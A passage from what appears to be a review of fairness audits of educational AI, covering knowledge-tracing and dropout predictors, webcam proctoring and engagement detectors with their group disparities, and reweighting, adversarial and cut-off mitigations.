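| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

On the Eedi data, all four models predicted poorer pupils' answers less well than other pupils', and none of 200 random shuffles of the labels produced a gap as large. Gender made almost no difference, with an ABROCA of 0.004 or less. On the Open University data, the models did worse for women, and the gap stayed significant for three of the four after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 44 tests. The deprivation of a student's home area made no detectable difference in that data (ABROCA 0.004 to 0.005, p of 0.75 or more).

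### What a gap of 0.018 means for a student

In this audit each ABROCA is almost the same as the difference in AUC, so the groups' ROC curves hardly cross and the models are slightly worse for one group at nearly every cut-off. A gap of 0.018 means that, if we pair an answer a pupil got right with one a pupil got wrong, the model ranks the right answer higher in 18 fewer of every 1,000 pairs for poorer pupils than for other pupils. No pupil would notice that difference, though it could add up over a year of practice. Dang and colleagues didn't study what a system does with the predictions, and they don't claim immediate harm.

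The gap is larger when a 50% cut-off is used to turn the scores into predictions of right or wrong answers. The models then predicted a right answer about 11 percentage points less often for poorer pupils than for other pupils. Even a perfect model would show a gap of about seven points, because poorer pupils answered 52.9% of questions correctly and other pupils 60.0%. Imperfect models widen the gap because many of their scores are close to 50%, so a slightly lower average puts many more of them below the cut-off. If the scores are calibrated and roughly bell-shaped, models with AUCs like these would produce a gap of about 12 points, so the difference in how often the two groups answer correctly could explain the entire gap.

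At the same cut-off, the model's error rates for poorer pupils and other pupils differed by about nine points. That figure is the larger of two gaps, one for questions pupils got right and one for questions they got wrong. If it is the first, the model would underrate poorer pupils on about nine more of every 100 questions they could answer, and a practice system might set them exercises they didn't need. The same rough calculation gives an error gap of about ten points for a calibrated model, so the gap probably reflects the same conflict between calibration and equalised odds. Better engineering would shrink it only by making the predictions more accurate.

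An average can also hide bias on individual topics. The researchers computed AKT's ABROCA separately for 195 mathematics skills. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance in samples of that size, and the highest was 0.122. After correction, 39 skills were significant, a count the researchers treat as an upper limit because this test shuffled single answers. In a first-year mechanics course, the equivalent would be a system whose predictions are fair on most topics but badly wrong for one group on friction.

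### The most accurate model had the widest gap

AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi, by about four points of AUC, but it also had the largest socio-economic gap. Its ABROCA was 0.005 higher than DKT's (95% confidence interval 0.0025 to 0.0068, with both models compared on the same resampled pupils). Retraining from different random starting points barely changed the results. When the researchers removed only the estimates of question difficulty, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, level with the simpler models. This is good evidence that those estimates caused both the extra accuracy and the extra gap. In the Open University data, each assessment counted as its own skill, so question-level estimates could add little, and AKT was no more accurate than the other models.

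Dang and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that disadvantaged pupils "pay part of the bill" for AKT's higher accuracy. AKT's overall AUC is 0.042 higher than DKT's, and the gap between poorer pupils and others is only 0.005 wider. Its AUC for poorer pupils must therefore also be higher, by nearly 0.04, though they gained slightly less than others. The paper lists going back to an older model as one possible response to a failed audit. Here that would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for everyone, including the pupils it is meant to help. A department comparing two models should therefore look at each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

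### Two corrections that changed almost nothing

The researchers then retrained every model with two standard mitigations. Reweighting makes some answers count for more in training, using the weight

w = P(group) × P(result) ÷ P(group and result)

With the rates in Eedi's test data, a right answer from a poorer pupil would get a weight of about 1.11 and a wrong one 0.88, so that being poor is no longer correlated with answering wrongly. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the pupil's group from the model's internal state, and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate.

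Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 in any model that kept its accuracy. Only AKT, under full-strength adversarial training on the Open University data, showed a larger change. Its gender ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but its AUC also fell from 0.839 to 0.711, and the predictions were so noisy that the reduction in ABROCA was not significant (p = 0.20). Weaker adversarial training preserved AKT's accuracy but did not reduce the gender gap.

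A faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation, because the second network learned to guess the group for two of the four models at low strength and did no better than chance at full strength. The internal states therefore seem to have held little information about group to remove. Dang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from noisier results or less data for some groups. The Eedi data offer some support for this, since the test set averaged 148 predictions for each poorer pupil and 180 for each of the others. Poorer pupils also got more questions wrong, and pupils who guess more often on multiple-choice questions are harder to predict.

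The result also depends on the metric. Reweighting mainly raises or lowers a group's predictions together, while ABROCA depends only on their order within the group. Reweighting might therefore have narrowed the 11-point parity gap without changing ABROCA. The paper reports parity gaps only for the untreated models, so its result is strong evidence that these methods don't fix disparities in how students are ranked, but little evidence about whether they fix disparities in who gets flagged.

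Most of Eedi's pupils (71%) have no record of whether they were poor, which greatly limits the audit. If schools that keep better records also teach differently, the gap among pupils without this record could be larger or smaller than the one the audit found.

### Dropout and grade prediction

In an early audit within engineering, *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021), Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues used records of 667 computer engineering students at a European university, of whom 43% left after the first year and 9% were women. Their model used only what the university knew at enrolment, such as age, gender, nationality, type of school and admission grade, and no click data. They trained it on students who enrolled up to 2013 and tested it on 258 from later years, where it reached an AUC of 0.77.

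The calibrated version gave these average risks of dropping out:

| Group | Students who left | Students who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 45% |
| Women | 49% | 44% |
| Nationals | 66% | 42% |
| Foreign students | 74% | 61% |

The model barely distinguished women who left from women who stayed. A tutor working down the list from the highest predicted risk would have reached most of the struggling men before most of the struggling women. Foreign students who stayed had a higher average predicted risk than women who left, partly because foreign students dropped out more often, at 58% versus 41%.

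Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues conclude that the model was about equally accurate across groups, counting a difference under 20% as equity. Their figures don't support this for gender, because the calibrated model's AUC was 0.75 for men and 0.57 for women, a difference of about a third. But the figures can't establish a bias either, so they don't show whether the model worked for women. If women were 9% of the test students, there were about 23 of them, of whom perhaps ten left, and the confidence interval for the AUC gap of 0.18 would run from about −0.07 to 0.43.

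Newer audits have far more students, though mostly outside engineering. McConvey and colleagues trained their copy of Centennial's system on the college's own records, 102,353 of them from 2011 to 2019, and tested it on 15,461 students. Their paper treats completing as the positive outcome, so its "false positives" are students who didn't complete but whom the model expected to. For domestic students the error rates were:

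| Group | Non-completers the model missed | Completers it expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 10% |
| Men | 23% | 17% |
| Aged 19–20 | 20% | 21% |
| Aged 36–40 | 61% | 8% |

The model missed three in five of the non-completers in their late thirties. It would probably not flag a mature student who returned to college after years on a building site and is now struggling in calculus. Base rates are again at least part of the cause. Women completed more often than men (73% against 59%), and older students more often than the youngest, so the model gives women and older students higher chances of completing. As a result, more of those who struggle score above the cutoff and are not flagged.

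McConvey and colleagues argue that the three tiers amplify these gaps. The evidence for gender is modest. The model's miss rates for men and women already differed by eight or nine points before the sorting. Afterwards the gap was about 11 points, with 74% of the men who didn't complete labelled High Risk, compared with 63% of the women. Their stronger objection is that the college counts withdrawal, failure and transfer all as lack of success, so a student who moves to a better programme elsewhere gets the same label as one who gives up. They also found that the model relied heavily on features of the programme, such as its length, which raises the question of whether the college needs to score individuals. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools in which models based on communities predicted as well as models based on individual pupils, without using race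 or gender.

Collecting more data about students doesn't necessarily make predictions fairer. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* describes a model that predicted first-term grades less accurately for at-risk students than for others. Adding 33 measures of non-academic skills, gathered in the first three weeks, made the model slightly more accurate but no fairer. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), bias in performance predictors and learning dashboards can also come from the design of the inputs and from how people use and interpret the outputs. A university that replaces only its algorithm may therefore keep some of the bias.

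### Audits that found little or no bias

Some models do pass. Borchers and Baker cite an audit by Zambrano and colleagues, which found that an older kind of knowledge tracing and software that detects careless mistakes both worked almost equally well across race, gender, socio-economic status, special needs and first language. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) gives some support to the near absence of a gender gap on Eedi. It tested models that decline to predict when they are too uncertain, and they declined in 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unstated gender. A large gender gap in uncertainty would have shown up in these rates, but similar rates don't prove that the remaining predictions are equally accurate. The models declined more often for older pupils, up to 29% of cases, probably because older pupils face harder questions.

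Results like these still depend on which groups the auditor compares. Dang and colleagues cite an audit of the same older method in which Stinar and colleagues compared students by reading ability. It found little bias overall but far more on individual skills. Borchers and Baker note that most published audits in education report bias, which may partly reflect what researchers choose to write up.

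### Why results differ and don't transfer

Two audits of the Open University data show how much the results depend on the auditor's choices. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, used total clicks, average score and seven other features to predict whether 25,690 students would pass their courses. They found higher true-positive rates for women than for men, and for students without disabilities than for students with disabilities. Students from less deprived areas had a slight advantage. Dang and colleagues, using the same data source, found that models ranked women's results less accurately than men's, and they found no effect of disability or deprivation.

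The findings don't contradict each other, because the audits used the same source but differed in almost everything else. One predicted a course result and the other a single mark. One compared true-positive rates at a cut-off, which change with base rates, unlike the rankings that the other compared. Opoku and colleagues also counted students who withdrew as failing. Their click totals seem to cover the whole course, so a student who withdraws in week three will have few clicks because she has left. A model can look accurate on such data without being able to give a timely warning. It is also unclear which students the true-positive rates describe. The paper justifies the measure as a way to find everyone at risk, but defines sensitivity, another name for the same rate, as the share of passing students whom the model identifies.

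The definition of success can change the answer even when nothing else does. Dang and colleagues repeated their Open University audit with two lower marks as the line between right and wrong:

| Mark counted as right | ABROCA for women | ABROCA for students from deprived areas |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the official pass mark) | 0.032 to 0.039, significant | 0.032 to 0.039, significant |
| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014, not significant | Not given |
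| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019, significant | 0.004 to 0.005, not significant |

These significance levels do not account for the number of tests. At the threshold of 40, only about 1,100 of the 29,000 test submissions counted as wrong, so chance alone would produce a fairly high ABROCA. The p-values there reached 0.045. But 40 is the threshold that matters to a student at risk of failing, and an auditor who reported only the result at 70 would have told the university that deprivation made no difference.

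Cut-offs have a similar effect. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* found biases that varied by model and cut-off range. The choice of denominator can also change an audit's result. Among students who went on to fail, McConvey and colleagues' copy of the Centennial system labelled a larger share of international students than domestic students High Risk. Among all students in the Ontario records they used for *Fairness Theatre*, domestic students had the highest flag rates and international students had the highest predicted success. A college could cite either result when asked whether its system flags too many international students.

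A model is also applied to different students each year. Yao, Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change, and both could easily happen on the design course. If the lecturer puts the lectures on video, everyone's clicks go up, and last year's cut-off for low activity no longer means the same thing. If a group project replaces the exam, the link between clicks and failing changes, perhaps more for students who used to do well in exams by studying alone. In either case last year's audit is out of date, even if the software hasn't changed.

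Moving a model to another university changes all of this, along with the mix of students and the definition of dropping out. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) studies several ways of sharing dropout models between universities and evaluates accuracy and fairness separately for each. A vendor's report that its model treated women fairly on a large online business degree is a reason to consider the product, but an engineering department that buys it still needs to run its own test on data pooled over several years.

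## Checking systems that watch faces, gaze and behaviour on camera

Camera-based engagement detection estimates students' attention or emotion from webcam video, which can capture activity that leaves no clicks, such as reading a downloaded PDF. Exam proctoring software uses similar steps to flag possible cheating. Most tests of these systems come from schools, general science courses and the companies that sell the software.

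### From a video to a score

Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, built a typical engagement detector. In an American school, 137 pupils played a physics game with a $30 webcam on each monitor. Trained observers in the room noted whether each pupil looked engaged, bored, confused, frustrated or delighted. The system then worked in four steps:

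1. Find the face in each frame of the video.
2. Estimate the angle of the head and the activity of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise the eyebrows.
3. Summarise these estimates over the few seconds before each observation.
4. Train a classifier to predict the observer's label from the summary.

Newer systems often replace the muscle estimates with a neural network that processes the whole image, and some also track gaze.

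Proctoring software may need only the first step. Respondus Monitor, which about 1,500 colleges and universities use, flags a stretch of video if it finds no face for long enough. It combines its flags into a priority score that instructors can use to choose which recordings to review. Some tools also use head pose and gaze direction, such as Proctify, which *AI Cards* (2024) describes. Others check the face against an ID photo.

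An audit has to test separately whether the software finds the face, whether it reads the expression correctly, and whether the observers' labels measured engagement at all, because a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the others. In the physics game, the software couldn't register a face in 34% of the observations, because of poor light, quick movements, turned heads or hands on faces. Bosch and colleagues discarded those cases, so their accuracy figures cover only the remaining two-thirds. If the discarded cases come mostly from one group, a detector can look fair only because the figures omit them.

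### Faces the software doesn't find

The main independent study of proctoring flags on real students is *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022). It covers Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. A researcher classified each student's skin tone from a photograph.

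| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | "Missing from frame" flags | Exam time with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 92% |

Some students had dozens of flags, so the averages for 41 people could depend on a few recordings. The researchers compared ranks, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and the differences were still significant. Black students also got more flags than White students.

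Women and men got similar numbers of flags overall. The paper's conclusion that darker-skinned women fared much worse than darker-skinned men is less certain. There were only 24 such women and 17 such men, and the software detected their faces for 78% and 81% of the exam. Finding a significant result for the women but not for the smaller group of men doesn't show that the two groups differ.

These gaps don't account for students' actual behaviour, and a flag is correct if the student really left the frame. The researchers therefore watched recordings of 298 students and found no significant differences by skin tone in leaving the frame, covering the face, background noise or possible cheating. They didn't count how often each student left the frame, so they couldn't check individual flags. Even so, behaviour alone seems unlikely to explain nearly six times as many "missing" flags.

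The recordings also raise doubts about whether the flags indicate cheating. Twelve students did something that looked like cheating, and the software gave eight of them its lowest priority. The other four, a third of the twelve, got a medium or high priority, compared with 18% of all students. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The developer's own test gave a much better result. Klum and Smetters (2022), in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, ran the software on 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants answering questions. The software wrongly reported someone missing in 92 videos (0.2%), with no significant difference between men and women. The error rate was higher for the darkest skin tone, but only in dark lighting. The company now describes fairness as "a footnote rather than a headline", after errors fell to 18 in a 2025 update.

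That claim is stronger than the test results justify. People talking to a camera mostly face it, while students in an exam rest their heads on their hands and look down at their working, and Klum and Smetters acknowledge that the footage lacks such behaviour. Each participant also appears in about 15 videos, so two people could account for all 18 errors. The software has probably improved since 2020, but only a new test on exam recordings could show whether the gap at Louisville has closed. There seems to be no newer independent test on real students.

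A similar dispute concerns Proctorio, another proctoring tool. A student tested its face detection on FairFace, a public set of photographs. The software missed 40% of White faces and 33% of Latino faces, according to downes.ca's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, and over half of Black faces, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio objects that FairFace includes children, cartoons and partly hidden faces but no webcam images, and says outside auditors found no measurable bias. The objection is fair for the overall error rates, since software that missed 40% of White students would be unusable. The test is still a reason to ask for the auditors' reports, including the footage they used and the results for each group.

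### Lighting, cameras and income

Klum and Smetters found that the skin-tone difference disappeared when they controlled for lighting. This helps an engineer decide what to fix, but students have to take exams in the rooms available to them. When the law student Areeb Khan tried to sign in to a practice bar exam, the software failed to identify his face and reported poor lighting as the cause. He then tried the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. At Louisville, students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them. If one group sits in bad light more often, an analysis that adjusts for lighting leaves out part of the harm to that group. The audit should therefore report the gap both with and without the adjustment.

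Light, webcams and internet connections also depend partly on money. Klum and Smetters list poor webcams and slow connections among the causes of errors, but consider them less important than lighting. The Louisville study couldn't measure their effect properly, because students with slow connections were more likely to have no recording and so were left out of the data. None of these studies compares flags by family income. An auditor can start by counting missing recordings in each income group.

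Extra light is an imperfect remedy for failed face detection. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) cites Black and Afro-Latina students who shone bright lights on their faces so that the software would detect them, and who found this uncomfortable and disruptive. It also describes tools that flag looking away or unusual movements. These can flag neurodivergent students who make repetitive movements, which brighter light would not prevent.

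### People who check the flags

Respondus points out that a flag doesn't mean a violation has occurred, because an instructor reviews the video. This review protects students only if reviewers treat groups alike. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* that proctors tended to report fewer violations by test-takers of similar nationality to their own and more by others. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions based on AI signals may have been less prone to nationality bias than decisions based on human judgement alone.

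Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested reviewers more directly. They attached fake alerts for copying text to sessions of the Duolingo English Test in which neither the software nor proctors had found any misconduct. The proctors didn't know about the experiment. The alerts supposedly came from typing patterns, but proctors had to look for supporting evidence in the video. Proctors rejected these shares of the fake alerts:

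| Test-takers | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five false accusations against Chinese test-takers. The revised guidelines told proctors to dismiss an alert if the video showed nothing suspicious. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, and the two rounds used different sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Proctors also rejected more genuine alerts after the change, 13% compared with 9% before.

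### Engagement scores by gender, age and ethnicity

The public datasets behind many engagement detectors have labels that differ between groups. In *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model*, Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) examined DAiSEE, a set of 9,068 ten-second clips. Ten crowd workers rated each clip on a four-level scale. The most common label was "high" engagement for men and "very high" for women. A model trained on these labels rated 43% of women's clips "very high", compared with 23% of men's.

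The women may have been more engaged, or the raters may have judged women's faces differently. Thiering and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell which, and conclude that an ideal classifier would give both groups the same spread of scores. This standard, called demographic parity, is right only if the men and women were equally engaged. The researchers also tested the model on clips with equal numbers of men and women at each label, and it still rated men lower. This suggests that the model adds its own bias, although noisy labels can also create a gap between men and women with the same label, just as noisy reference marks can.

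The model was also a poor detector. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "high". It put no clip in either of the two lowest engagement levels, so it would never have alerted a lecturer to a disengaged student.

*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports the test closest to engineering teaching. It uses the DIPSER dataset, which has 57 students in activities that range from lectures to robotics experiments. Experts rated attention from 1 to 5, and the models estimated it from facial images, smartwatch readings or both. The best model was off by 0.283 points on average, compared with 0.312 for giving every student the average rating from the training data.

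The average errors for women and men differed by only 0.015 points, but the test set had six women and three men. The age groups differed by 0.126 points, and the oldest group had one student. Other software had estimated the students' gender, age and ethnicity from their faces. It classified about 95% of them as White, so the researchers left ethnicity out. These results therefore can't establish whether the model is fair to any of these groups.

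Evidence on ethnicity is older and just as limited. Bosch and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Whitehill and others that trained an engagement detector on 26 Black students. Its AUC was 0.73 for Black students and 0.69 for a separate group of eight White and Asian American students. Bosch and colleagues found some evidence that their own detectors generalized across genders and ethnic groups, but the results varied more than they did across days.

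### Who labels the expressions

An emotion detector learns the habits of the people who label its training data. In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (2019), experts in the United States and Turkey labelled students' emotions. Experts agreed with others from their own country but "fairly poorly" with those from the other country. Detectors trained on the two sets of labels also performed differently. For boredom during lessons, the facial detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.67 with the American labels and 0.86 with the Turkish ones. The higher score doesn't show that the Turkish labels were more accurate, because F1 also tends to be higher when a label is common. An auditor who uses labels from only one country would miss the disagreement between the two groups of experts.

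Where students live may matter too, though the evidence comes from detectors that use activity logs instead of cameras. Bosch and colleagues report that in the study of urban, suburban and rural students that Baker and Hawn cite, detectors trained on one group and applied to another had an average AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.65 for those trained on all three. In contrast, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) studied 69,174 users of an online mathematics platform and found that models trained on one group worked about as well on the others. But they grouped users by patterns of platform use and demographic features, so the studies didn't test the same thing.

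### Running the audit

1. Ask the supplier for the raw outputs, including when the software lost a face and the reason for each flag. A priority score alone mixes internet faults with behaviour.
2. Record balanced test footage. Recruit equal numbers of volunteers from each skin-tone group, with women and men in each, and include people who wear glasses or headscarves.
3. Film every volunteer in good light, dim light and light from behind, with a good webcam and a cheap one. Have them do what engineering students do in exams, such as sketching a free-body diagram on paper.
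4. For each group and condition, count the minutes per hour in which the software loses a face that is in view.
5. On real recordings, have people check a sample of flagged and unflagged stretches, and compare false-alarm rates between groups.
6. For an engagement detector, have labellers from different backgrounds rate the same clips separately. Measure agreement within and between backgrounds, then compare the detector's errors by group under each set of labels.
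7. Plant some false flags to test the people who review them.

Filming the same people in every condition separates the effect of light from differences between people. The number of people still limits how certain the result can be, however many hours they record. If the software works for all 20 darker-skinned volunteers, it could still fail for up to about 14% of such students. Reviewers of real recordings can see the student's skin colour, so they can't work blind as markers can. The audit therefore needs reviewers from several backgrounds.

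When software flags students for possible cheating in an exam, the false-alarm rate matters most because a false accusation can do serious harm. *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (Fauss and Choi, 2025) proposes limiting that rate for every group. A developer could meet a requirement for equal rates by accusing more innocent students in the group with the lower rate, but couldn't meet a limit that way.

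### Whether a face can show attention

Critics of engagement detection object that attention isn't visible in any student's face, so equal error rates across groups wouldn't make the system fair. For example, software that labels 40% of students inattentive at random has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. It meets equalised odds even though its labels are unrelated to whether students are paying attention.

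Real detectors do only slightly better than that. In the physics game, no facial measure differed between engaged and other pupils by more than 0.16 standard deviations. The engagement detector's AUC was 0.68, and its error rates imply that about 63% of the pupils it would have labelled "not engaged" were engaged according to the observers. The observers themselves could record only visible signs of engagement. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* (2022), a review of virtual-learning datasets, reports that the datasets don't define engagement consistently.

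Developers reply that a detector can be useful without being accurate for everyone. Bosch and colleagues point out that their detector beat chance for every state they tested, in a noisy classroom and on pupils whose data had not been used to train it. It did much better on delight (AUC 0.87) and on off-task behaviour such as chatting or using a phone (0.82). They intended it for educational games, where a wrong guess might give a pupil an unneeded hint. For proctoring, Klum and Smetters argue instead that face detection only determines whether a face is present and infers nothing about the student's mind.

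These replies are reasonable for things a person can see and check on the video, such as an empty chair or a conversation with a neighbour, but they don't justify scoring attention. A student who stares at the wall may be working out where a bracket will fail, and no reviewer can tell from the recording. The case for scoring attention is weaker still if the score counts towards a participation grade, and European Union law prohibits most emotion recognition in education. Before comparing groups, a department should test whether the detector can predict something other than an observer's impression, such as answers to questions asked straight after the clip. If it doesn't clearly beat a constant guess, the department should reject it without spending money on balanced footage.

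## Correcting a biased model and testing it again

A mitigation changes a model's data, training or cut-offs to reduce a bias that an audit has measured. A department that trained its own model to identify at-risk students can change all three, but one that buys predictions from a vendor can usually change only how it uses the scores.

### Better training data

The easiest correction is often to replace a bad input. The at-risk model described earlier counted active days, so it overstated the risk of a student who downloaded all her files on one Sunday. Counting the files she opened instead would give her the same predicted risk however she spread out her reading, and the department wouldn't need to know which students work evenings.

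Other models need more training examples from a group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied an automated grader that scored California eighth-graders' science answers from 0 to 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and very few of theirs earned full marks. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite other pupils' full-mark answers in the style of real answers by English learners. A second model discarded rewrites that didn't read like a pupil's work. On one question, adding 20 of these rewrites to about 1,400 training answers reduced the gap between the groups, beyond the gap in human scores, from 0.028 points to 0.008. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five questions tested.

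These gaps are small, at most 1.4 marks out of 100, and they varied considerably between training runs. Simply duplicating or paraphrasing the few real answers helped little, and it increased the bias on one question. The method also assumes that content and style can be separated, which is reasonable for a stress calculation but less so for a report that has to argue for a design.

### Reweighting

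Reweighting, one of the two corrections in the knowledge-tracing audit, makes some records count for more in training. Each record's weight is P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome), which is the share of students who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Lin and Stinar's *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* uses a dataset of 145 higher-education students in which 42 of 87 men and 15 of 58 women passed. The weight for a woman who passed is 0.4 × 0.393 ÷ 0.1034, or 1.52.

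| | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who passed | 15 | 1.52 | 22.8 |
| Women who failed | 43 | 0.82 | 35.2 |
| Men who passed | 42 | 0.81 | 34.2 |
| Men who failed | 45 | 1.17 | 52.8 |

In the weighted data, 39% of women and 39% of men pass, compared with 26% and 48% in the original data, so gender alone no longer helps the model predict the outcome. On this dataset, reweighting reduced the average difference in error rates between women and men from 0.15 to 0.07. But the AUC also fell from 0.77 to 0.60, a large drop, though its size is uncertain with so few students.

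Reweighting pushes a model towards demographic parity, which is often the wrong goal for an at-risk flag. If 40% of group A and 20% of an equally large group B fail, both groups have a 30% failure rate in the weighted data. A model trained on those data will tend to understate the risk for students in A and overstate it for students in B. If flagged students receive tutoring, tutoring hours will then move away from the group with more failing students. Reweighting makes more sense when the recorded outcomes are unfair. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighting from pass-fail outcomes to numerical ones, such as marks.

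### Trials on student records

Opoku and colleagues compared four corrections using data from their 25,690 Open University students. Besides reweighting, they tried suppression, which deletes the protected attribute, and disparate-impact removal, which adjusts each input until every group has the same distribution of values. If the median student with a job logs 600 clicks and the median student without one logs 1,200, disparate-impact removal gives both the same number. This is right if clicks undercount the work of students with jobs, but it hides a real problem if those students are studying less. The fourth method, calibrated equalised odds, adjusts the finished model's predictions.

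Disparate-impact removal brought true-positive rates closer together by gender, age and disability, and suppression did so by neighbourhood deprivation. For gender, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of passing and failing students classified correctly) stayed near 0.78 with every method. Calibrated equalised odds did worst on the other attributes, with lower accuracy and larger gaps for age and deprivation. These results probably overstate how well the successful methods work, because the before-and-after comparison for each attribute shows whichever correction came out best. The effect on accuracy is also unclear, since the paper's figures for the uncorrected model imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, not 0.78.

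Stinar and Bosch got a much worse result on the Texas test data. Four corrections applied to three models improved the fairness measures by 22% on average, but the AUCs fell from an already low 0.58 to 0.62 to between 0.38 and 0.53, so the corrected models did about as well as guessing, or worse. Reweighting shrank and reversed one model's gap in predicted pass rates, from −0.62 to +0.11, but widened another's from 0.11 to 0.29. Each record carried at most one demographic label, and disparate-impact removal changed some pupils' label from "Female" to "Asian". Stinar and Bosch warn that the correction itself may cause pupils who need help to miss it.

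Lin and Stinar tested whether methods that change the data more also remove more bias. They applied four methods to four datasets of 145 to 714 students and measured how far each method shifted the inputs. Two of the methods create synthetic students by blending real ones: SMOTE balances only the outcomes, while Fair-SMOTE also balances the groups. These are the results for 395 pupils' maths grades:

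| Correction | AUC | Gap in predicted pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Reweighting | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| SMOTE | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Disparate-impact removal | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Reweighting worked well here. Disparate-impact removal closed the gap completely enough to look like the winner, but its model ranked pupils worse than chance.

Across the datasets, the amount of change was not strongly related to the amount of bias removed. The study covered only 16 combinations and reported no correlation coefficient, so a moderate link remains possible. It is also hard to believe that disparate-impact removal raised the AUC on a physics course from 0.63 to 0.89, because the method adds no information about who will pass. Departments can still learn from the study not to assume that a light correction is safe or that a drastic one is effective.

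### Penalties during training

A developer can also change what the model is trained to minimise:

loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ buys a smaller gap with more prediction error. Adversarial training instead rewards the model when a second model guesses students' groups badly:

loss = prediction error − λ × second model's error

The second model's inputs determine the kind of fairness. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that using only the main model's predictions as inputs pushes the main model towards equal prediction rates, while adding the true outcomes pushes it towards equalised odds.

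*Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Hou and Chen, 2026) combined adversarial training with resampling and fairness constraints on Portuguese school data. The demographic-parity gap fell from 15.3% to 4.2%, and Hou and Chen report that accuracy stayed high. But when Dang and colleagues audited four knowledge-tracing models, adversarial training changed almost nothing unless it ruined the predictions.

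For essay scoring, Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, compared several methods on about 30,800 essays. Their model under-scored good essays by second-language writers relative to equally rated essays by native speakers. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the first gap below is about ten marks out of 100:

| Training | Gap on high-scoring essays | Agreement with human scores (QWK) |
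|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Reweighting | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Adversarial | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Matched pairs | 0.062 | 0.756 |

The matched-pairs method trains the model to represent essays similarly when their human scores are nearly the same, whichever group wrote them. It improved the results in both columns but lowered scores by about 0.03 overall, so part of the gap may have closed because native speakers lost marks. Most of the second-language essays came from a separate collection, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same quality in both groups.

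### Adjusting cut-offs and marks

Setting a separate cut-off for each group requires no access to the model. Suppose an at-risk model with a 40% cut-off catches 75% of the men who will fail but only 55% of the women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 32% might raise their figure to 75% but also flag more women who will pass.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a common tool for correcting biased models in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. Cut-offs chosen for demographic parity narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. All four small-gap cases concerned loans, so they are weak evidence about students, but they are a reason not to correct a model whose gap could be due to chance.

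The education test used the same 395 maths pupils as Lin and Stinar. Separate cut-offs reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.01 with one model but widened it from 0.24 to 0.36 with another, a random forest. The random forest had fitted its training records almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records didn't suit new pupils. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records held out of training, the gap fell to 0.007.

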